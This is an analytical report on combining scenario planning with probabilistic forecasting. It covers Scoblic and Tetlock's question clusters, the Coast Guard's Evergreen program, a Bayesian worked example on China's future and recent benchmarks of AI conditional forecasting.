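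Chermack and colleagues also describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center where scenarios failed to dislodge a focal hypothesis. In 2005 the center's new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the center acted as an "integrator" linking NASA with companies and foreign partners. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, which kept the old assumptions. In 2020 a SpaceX capsule carried NASA astronauts to the space station. The center did gradually adopt the integrator idea, but the study, led by an insider with three decades at NASA, can't separate the effect of the scenarios from that of SpaceX's success.

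Scoblic admitted to Mechanical Dolphin that a scenario can itself become the focal hypothesis. For example, in one story from his nuclear workshop, Donald Trump wins the 2024 election, again withdraws from the Paris climate agreement and ends American support for Ukraine's forces, after which Russia captures Kyiv in mid-2025. Trump did win and did leave the agreement, but Kyiv did not fall. A reader who was checking off events might have become too confident that it would.

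### Vivid stories and the conjunction error

Forecasters have a more basic complaint, which Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate with a war between the United States and China. People might think a war set off by a clash in the Taiwan Strait more likely than a war with any cause at all. That is impossible, because every war that starts in the strait is also a war. In symbols,

P(war and Taiwan trigger) = P(war) × P(Taiwan trigger | war),

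where the last term is the chance that a war, if it happens, starts in the strait. If the chance of war is 5% and 60% of the ways it could happen begin there, by probability, the more detailed story has a chance of 3%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they tested it on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would break off. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high.

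People easily make this mistake with scenarios because scenarios need detail to be useful. A story with eight steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a 17% chance of coming true, yet the steps may make it more convincing. Scenario planners reply that they aren't predicting anything. That answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but a reader may still treat the story as a forecast when setting a budget. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, object to policymakers using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technology. Writing four contrasting stories reminds readers that none of them is certain to happen, but readers could still overestimate how likely each one is.

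### Twenty years of scenarios at the Coast Guard

Scoblic's main evidence that scenarios help a real organization comes from the third essay of his dissertation, a qualitative study of the U.S. Coast Guard. He told Harvard Business Review's podcast how the Coast Guard's scenario program began. In 1998 the service's commandant, Admiral James Loy, thought daily operations such as rescues and drug patrols had crowded out strategy. Loy set up a small planning office, with a few hundred thousand dollars a year for outside consultants, and it ran an exercise called Long View.

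The planners chose four forces: the role of the federal government, the strength of the economy, the range of threats to American society and the demand for maritime services. Combining two extremes of each gave 16 possible worlds, which they cut to five. In "Planet Enterprise," multinational corporations had become the dominant powers. In "Taking on Water," the economy was struggling and the environment was badly damaged. The planners then wrote ten strategies that they thought would help in all five worlds. They also concluded that the Coast Guard's split into two halves, one handling safety and environmental regulation and the other running operations, did not make sense in any of the futures. The service experimented with bringing the halves together, but rethought its whole structure only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2003 Long View became Project Evergreen, which repeats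 the exercise every four years.

Scoblic found that Evergreen gave people a way to think about the distant future and led them to do so more often. It also helped them act in the present. He saw that exploring what the Coast Guard might do next helped it improve what it already did, and vice versa, although management scholars often treat the two as competing for an organization's attention. Participants also came to think differently about time. Scoblic called the approach "scrappy foresight" because the program was cheap and most participants were pilots or ship drivers with no special reputation for strategy.

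His study makes it credible that people valued the exercises, since even skeptics told him they did. It is much weaker evidence that Evergreen changed what the Coast Guard did. There is no similar service that didn't use scenarios to compare it with, and the government reorganized much of its security work after September 11 anyway. Scoblic also chose a program that had lasted more than twenty years because he wanted to know how such programs survive, so his study can't show how often they fail. Studies of many organizations have a different problem. NDU Press (2019) mentions one in which large European companies that used foresight made significant gains in profit and market value, but successful companies can also more easily afford it.

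A 2020 RAND study of the Coast Guard was less favorable. *The Coast Guard* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes RAND's finding that the service's strategy-making and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to structured foresight. None of the documents that fed into the budget had a robust link to Evergreen's work. CNAS also scored eight Coast Guard strategy papers for signs of strategic thinking, and none got more than 3 out of 15. A Marine Corps paper scored 15, but the author had picked it because the Marines had just remade themselves, and nobody else checked the scoring.

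Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019) credits foresight with the Coast Guard's 2005 decision to prepare more for Arctic missions, which counts in Evergreen's favor. But Congress's auditors found in 2016 that the Coast Guard couldn't tell whether its Arctic work was achieving anything. Scoblic and RAND could both be right if officers learned to think about the 2040s but the budget process didn't change, though that would be a smaller success than the one Scoblic describes.

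The Coast Guard has since tried to tie Evergreen more closely to decisions. In *Paratus Futurum*, Ziegler (2024) describes a game that RAND researchers built from Evergreen scenarios, in which teams spread scarce resources over about twenty years while new crises upset their plans. Teams that received the service's 2022 strategy made very different choices and could use it to justify them all, which suggests that the strategy ruled out very little. Shapiro (2025) reports in *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* that more than 120 experts took part in Evergreen workshops in 2024 on space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war. The service planned to start turning the results into operational concepts in October 2025, as part of its Force Design 2028 reforms, which would begin to build the kind of link to decisions that RAND found missing.

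### Making imagination routine

In his 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Learning from the Future," Scoblic presented foresight as a way for leaders to make strategy in a crisis. On the magazine's podcast, he urged them to keep moving between imagining the future and acting in the present, instead of holding one exercise at a corporate retreat. He thought a foresight exercise could have led healthcare companies to replace their fax machines before Covid-19. During the pandemic, faxes slowed both treatment and data collection. The example is weak, because simply extending the trend toward digital records would have led to the same conclusion.

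Scoblic has also studied why governments neglect the long term. The usual explanation is incentives, such as the two-year terms of members of the House of Representatives. He thinks short-termism is also a way of coping with uncertainty, since officials find it easier to work on next year, which they can partly predict, than on the next twenty years. If so, telling them to care more about the future would do little good unless they also had a method for thinking about it.

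This is probably part of the explanation, but the Coast Guard's experience suggests that it is far from all of it. By 2018 the service had put off $900 million of maintenance on its buildings and shore facilities, even though it had been practicing foresight for twenty years and there is little uncertainty about whether a roof will wear out.

Scoblic proposed a President's Foresight Advisory Board, led by political appointees and staffed by people on rotating loan from federal agencies. No president appears to have created it. He later became an adviser to the Federal Foresight Advocacy Alliance, which wants an Office of Strategic Foresight in the White House or its budget office. The alliance's founders told Compass Magazine in *A Bold Call for the Creation of a U.S. Office* that the government still had no central office for foresight, and that earlier efforts had failed to establish foresight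 at the highest levels. The idea also has supporters on the right. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) makes foresight one of three parts of a plan to prepare the government for AI.

Requiring organizations to imagine the future can also lead them to treat it as a formality. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave few details of how they had built the scenarios or how the scenarios had affected their strategy, and the researchers concluded that many treated the work as "box-ticking."

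Britain already has a central foresight team. Its latest work, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For that earlier set, the team took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The new version adds job losses from AI as a sixth uncertainty. Its five futures range from "Slow Burn," in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of mental tasks in 2030, to "Take-Off," in which it beats experts at nearly all of them and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

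Like Scoblic, the Government Office for Science separates uncertainty from risk, and it gives no likelihoods for the five futures. Departments can still use them to find policies that would help in all five. But a minister who can prepare properly for mass unemployment or AI-enabled cyberattacks, but not both, would also need to know how likely each is.

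## Joining scenarios to forecasts

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock propose joining scenarios to forecasts because scenarios offer "too panoramic a view of the future" and forecasts "too narrow a glimpse." Ministers can't tell which of five scenarios to prepare for first if they have no odds, and they may not know what a single precise forecast means for policy. The paper joins the two methods with question clusters, which are varied sets of short-term forecasting questions whose answers should show which of several imagined long-term futures is emerging.

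Planners first write their scenarios in the usual way. They then look for signposts, which are events that should happen early on the way to one future but not the others. They turn these signposts into questions precise enough to forecast. Forecasters put odds on each question and revise them as news comes in. Once events have settled some of the questions, the planners update the scenarios and write new ones.

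Covid-19 was a fairly easy case for joining scenarios to forecasts. Axios' *A new science of prediction* describes one scenario in which countries soon control the virus and another in which it lasts for years and unravels globalization. Forecasters could estimate the chance of distributing an effective vaccine by the following spring, and if they were doubtful, leaders should plan for the virus to last for years. This one forecast is almost enough to choose between the scenarios. The article's main example, the future of China, is much harder.

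### Four futures for China

In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China's place in the world thirty years later. "Triumphant China" dominates in most domains. "Ascendant China" is the leading power in Asia and some other regions. "Stagnant China" has low growth and social unrest, and "Imploding China" faces a crisis that threatens its existence. Scoblic and Tetlock place the four roughly on a two-by-two grid, with the strength of China's political leadership on one axis and of its economy on the other. They suggest three questions that might give early notice of a triumphant China:

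- Will China have de facto control of Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, on December 31, 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will the China Global Television Network have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America, the American government's broadcaster?

If forecasters raised the odds on Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the U.S. Navy would want to know at once. That change alone shouldn't settle anyone's view of what China will be like in 2050. But if the forecasts for all three questions moved in China's favor, Washington might want to change its strategy.

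Taiwan still held Itu Aba at the end of 2020, and China reported growth of 5.2% for 2023. Neither result is much evidence against a triumphant China, because the island question closed less than three months after the article came out, and growth above 10% would have been surprising even for a country on its way to dominance. The broadcasting question is flawed because the Chinese network could have overtaken Voice of America without gaining viewers. In March 2025 the Trump administration put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave.

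### The advantages over older warning lists

American intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs. In the early 1960s, one list covered actions, such as large troop maneuvers, that might come before an attack by the Soviet Union and its allies. Scoblic and Tetlock argue that such lists invite confirmation bias and that analysts are poor at telling which events matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. Axios adds that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize eight years later.

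The article claims four advantages for question clusters:

1. The questions are precise, so nobody can argue afterwards about what counted as a large troop maneuver.
2. Planners choose questions that could prove a scenario wrong, which makes confirmation bias less likely.
3. A varied set of questions, like a varied set of investments, keeps one unimportant signpost from having too much influence.
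4. Forecasters give the odds of an event in advance, so policymakers can act before it happens.

Joining scenarios to forecasts clearly adds precision, and early odds are useful when the forecasters are good. Whether it reduces confirmation bias depends on how well planners choose the questions. In the China example, "yes" to any question favors the Triumphant China scenario, but "no" to the first two would hardly count against it. A varied cluster of questions can also reduce the weight of a trivial signpost and still omit an important one that everyone missed. For example, a cluster written in 2012 would probably not have included a question about CRISPR.

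### A worked example

The article doesn't explain how to turn answers about signposts into probabilities for scenarios. The standard method is Bayes's rule, which multiplies each scenario's starting probability by the chance of seeing the signpost if that scenario is true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers below are this report's own illustration.

| Scenario | Starting odds | Chance of the signpost | Odds if it occurs | Odds if it does not |
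|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triumphant China | 25% | 60% | 57% | 14% |
| Ascendant China | 25% | 30% | 29% | 24% |
| Stagnant China | 25% | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| Imploding China | 25% | 5% | 5% | 32% |

For Triumphant China, 0.25 × 0.60 is 0.15. The same product summed over all four scenarios is 0.2625, and 0.15 / 0.2625 is about 57%. (Because of rounding, the last two columns add up to 101%.)

The sum of 0.2625 is also the overall probability of the signpost under the planners' assumptions, about 26%. If good forecasters put it at 10%, the planners must have the starting odds or the conditional chances wrong. Planners can therefore use forecasts to find mistakes in the scenarios, and to update the scenarios' odds, before any signpost is settled. Each ten-point rise in the forecast for this signpost adds about four points to the probability of Triumphant China, as long as the news behind the rise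 affects the scenarios only through the signpost.

The weakest numbers are in the column of conditional chances, because there are no past cases from which to count how often this signpost occurs on the way to a triumphant China. If the 60% should have been 40%, the chance of Triumphant China rises only to 47%. When the signpost occurs, however, only the ratios between the conditional chances matter, so halving all four would leave the new odds unchanged. Planners who agree only that the signpost is most likely under Triumphant China can still agree that its occurrence makes that future more likely.

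Signposts can also duplicate each other. Suppose a second signpost has the same four chances and also occurs. If the two are independent within each scenario, the probability of Triumphant China rises to 78%. If the second always accompanies the first, it adds no information and the probability stays at 57%. A crisis over Taiwan might lead China to seize an island and impose an embargo, and an analyst who counted these as independent evidence would become too confident.

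The table also leaves out any future that nobody imagined. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) identifies this as a problem with putting probabilities on scenarios, since a set of scenarios may not cover everything that could happen. Suppose the planners add "none of these" and start all five futures at 20%. They now have to estimate the chance of the signpost in a future they can't describe, and they have no good way to do that. If they choose 5%, the probability of Triumphant China rises to 55% when the signpost occurs, but if they choose 90%, it rises only to 31%.

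### Does the method turn uncertainty into risk?

Scoblic and Tetlock write that the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournament had "transmuted uncertainty into measurable risk." Two years earlier, in *Beacon and Warning*, Scoblic had called some uncertainty irreducible. The two statements are compatible if they apply to different questions. Many short-term signposts, such as growth rates and election results, have plenty of analogues, so forecasters can estimate their probabilities well. The broader long-term outcome, such as China's place in the world in 2050, has no close analogue and remains uncertain.

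This is probably the best reading, but events with short deadlines can still lack useful precedents, as the surprise over the Millennium Problem suggests, and Tetlock's proliferation specialists forecast fairly well 25 years ahead. Under Scoblic's own definition of uncertainty, planners should choose signposts for their resemblance to past events rather than for how soon they fall due.

Even a perfect forecast of the signpost can become a forecast of the scenario only through the conditional probabilities that link the two, and those describe worlds that nobody has seen. The irreducible uncertainty therefore remains in the step from the short term to the long term. The article's promise of "a simple metric" for judging which future is most likely is too optimistic. A safer promise would be a reason to favor one imagined future over another.

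Signposts are proxies for long-run outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to extreme dangers, partly because such proxies are "elusive."

### The exchange in *Foresight*

*Foresight*, a journal of applied forecasting, reprinted Scoblic and Tetlock's article in 2021 and published six commentaries on it. Several critics doubted that anyone could combine the two methods under deep uncertainty, and stressed Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. Steve Morlidge called his piece "Risk vs. Uncertainty," and Mike Tremblay called his "Uncertainty Is the Human Condition." Paul Goodwin asked whether scenarios and probabilities are incompatible or complementary. Robert Fildes discussed using near-term questions for long-term uncertainties.

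Roy Batchelor and Stefan de Kok wrote about assigning probabilities to scenarios in finance and supply planning. Probabilities are easier to defend in these fields than in grand strategy. A retailer deciding how much stock to order can base its probabilities on years of sales records and check them against next month's sales.

Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied in the next issue with *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* The title presents the dispute as one between two ways of thinking. People can use both, since a forecaster often imagines how an event might come about before estimating its probability. But this doesn't answer critics who doubt that the estimate has any basis when the event is unprecedented, and Scoblic's own account of uncertainty gives them good reason to question it.

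### Choosing more informative questions

The Itu Aba question shows how easily planners can pick a signpost from which they will learn very little. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, including Tetlock, developed a method called conditional trees to find better ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and other existential risks, along with three superforecasters, about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They asked which earlier events would most change each person's estimate, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of the risk of extinction would change if it did or didn't happen.

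The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information," a measure of how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. A surprising event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen. Averaged over both possible answers, the signpost in the worked example would move the probability of Triumphant China by about 17 percentage points, while a signpost with a 3% chance under Triumphant China and 1% under the other scenarios would move it by less than one point.

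Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall, due in 2050, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response. The method took a lot of work, and the group of eight forecasters was small. The measure also reflects how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they should.

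The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems first did serious harm in a "warning shot," for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A reader, Will Aldred, objected that such an event might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the danger. With no past cases to consult, people can disagree even about whether a signpost indicates more danger or less.

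### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026 Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus published a fuller version of the combined method, *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. It has five steps:

1. **Define the issue.** The team settles the strategic question, the period it covers and who will use the results.
2. **Break the scenarios down.** The team writes scenarios and divides them into drivers (the large forces behind each future), subdrivers and observable signals. It turns the signals into forecasting questions and keeps those with the highest value of information.
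3. **Draw a forecasting map.** The map sorts the questions by signal and driver, so that readers can see what each one is for.
4. **Put the forecasts back into the scenarios.** The team adds the odds and the forecasters' reasons to the scenarios, and reconsiders its assumptions when an answer is surprising.
5. **Brief policymakers and repeat.** The team times this to fit the organization's planning cycle.

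The AI example maps the question of how the field will change now that companies sell AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) as desktop products. Metaculus's AI generated the map in a tool called Radiant. The map illustrates how to organize questions but does not establish whether they identify the right future.

The method is mostly a more explicit version of the 2020 proposal, in which Scoblic and Tetlock had already asked for diagnostic questions and regular updates. The new version puts drivers between the scenarios and the questions, keeps the forecasters' reasons along with their odds, and assigns work to project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. If a signpost occurs for an irrelevant reason, as could have happened with Voice of America, the team might notice by reading the forecasters' reasons. The team still has to judge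 how strongly each signal favors each scenario, and it can only break down futures it has imagined.

Scoblic and Tetlock thought the greatest obstacle to their method was organizational, and the history of government forecasting supports this view. *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021) counts a dozen forecasting projects that two American defense and intelligence research agencies started between 2008 and 2018. Nearly all had ended by early 2021. Some came to a natural end, while others met resistance from officials who feared for their careers or their standing as experts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which produced the new method, has also closed. Its archive at RAND records 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people.

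RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) still recommend combining scenarios with forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* presents forecasting as a supplement to scenario planning and other methods that intelligence analysts already use.

### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have compared the combined method with scenarios alone or forecasts alone. The closest experiments gave scenarios to people making forecasts. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes one in which participants received an optimistic scenario, a pessimistic one, both or neither. It concludes that the benefits of scenarios for forecasting performance are "only circumstantial." This is weak support for combining the two, but the experiments tested the reverse of what Scoblic and Tetlock proposed, which was to use forecasts to help people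 choose among scenarios.

A fair trial would randomly assign planning teams to use scenarios, forecasts or both, and then compare their decisions as well as their predictions. The lack of such a trial matters more because Good Judgment, which Tetlock co-founded, and Scoblic's consultancy, Event Horizon, have jointly marketed the combined method to companies and governments.

### Can AI make conditional forecasts?

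The combined method needs many conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely *Y* is if *X* happens, and AI could supply them cheaply. AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people, but that skill may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 wouldn't guess whether AI had yet passed the average smart person on these questions, though they thought it still trailed top superforecasters. A new test should give a better answer within months.

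Policymakers usually want to know what *X* would cause, which is harder still. In Alexander's example, the economy might do badly after a Democratic victory because a bad economy had helped the Democrats win. A correct conditional forecast would then link their victory to a weak economy even if the victory did nothing to weaken it. Such a forecast can be enough for a signpost, which only has to indicate which future is coming. A government deciding what to do also needs to know what its own action would change.

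Researchers can check such forecasts in a game because, unlike the real world, it can be rerun. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, trade and fight. They saved a game, changed one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and played on. All nine models in the comparison showed small average gains on the two changes tested, though Lee and colleagues call these tests demonstrations.

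*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a larger Freeciv study, tested how well eleven models could predict the effects of various changes to the game. Most did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they were poor at predicting by how much. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer and 0 is the score for predicting no effect, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting. The models also shifted their forecasts as much after trivial changes as after real ones. A planner who used them to judge signposts might therefore revise a strategy in response to a trivial change.

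AI does much better at forecasting the results of experiments. Vivalt (2026) had models forecast hundreds of effects from studies whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoff (*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*). The best model's median error was only 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were substantially better than assuming no effect or the average effect in other papers. Many similar experiments have been run before, and averaging over many participants removes much of the effect of chance. The strategist's problem is closer to the Freeciv one, in which a single change alters a single history.

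Question clusters also require forecasts that fit together, as the implied 26% did in the worked example. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures how large a guaranteed profit a bettor could make against AI probabilities for events based on stock returns. This is the kind of sure loss that Ramsey described. The models' forecasts became less coherent as the logical connections between events grew richer, and irrelevant details could make the incoherence ten times as bad. A large cluster of linked questions may therefore be harder for AI than its scores on separate questions suggest.

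Forecasters are already using AI for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* asks models how the risk of catastrophe would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Nobody will be able to check most of those answers soon, but Freeciv could test question clusters more quickly. Planners could write scenarios for the end of a game, have forecasters or AI predict signposts a few dozen turns ahead, and then play on to see whether the cluster had pointed to the right scenario. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting Freeciv's rule-based players may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.
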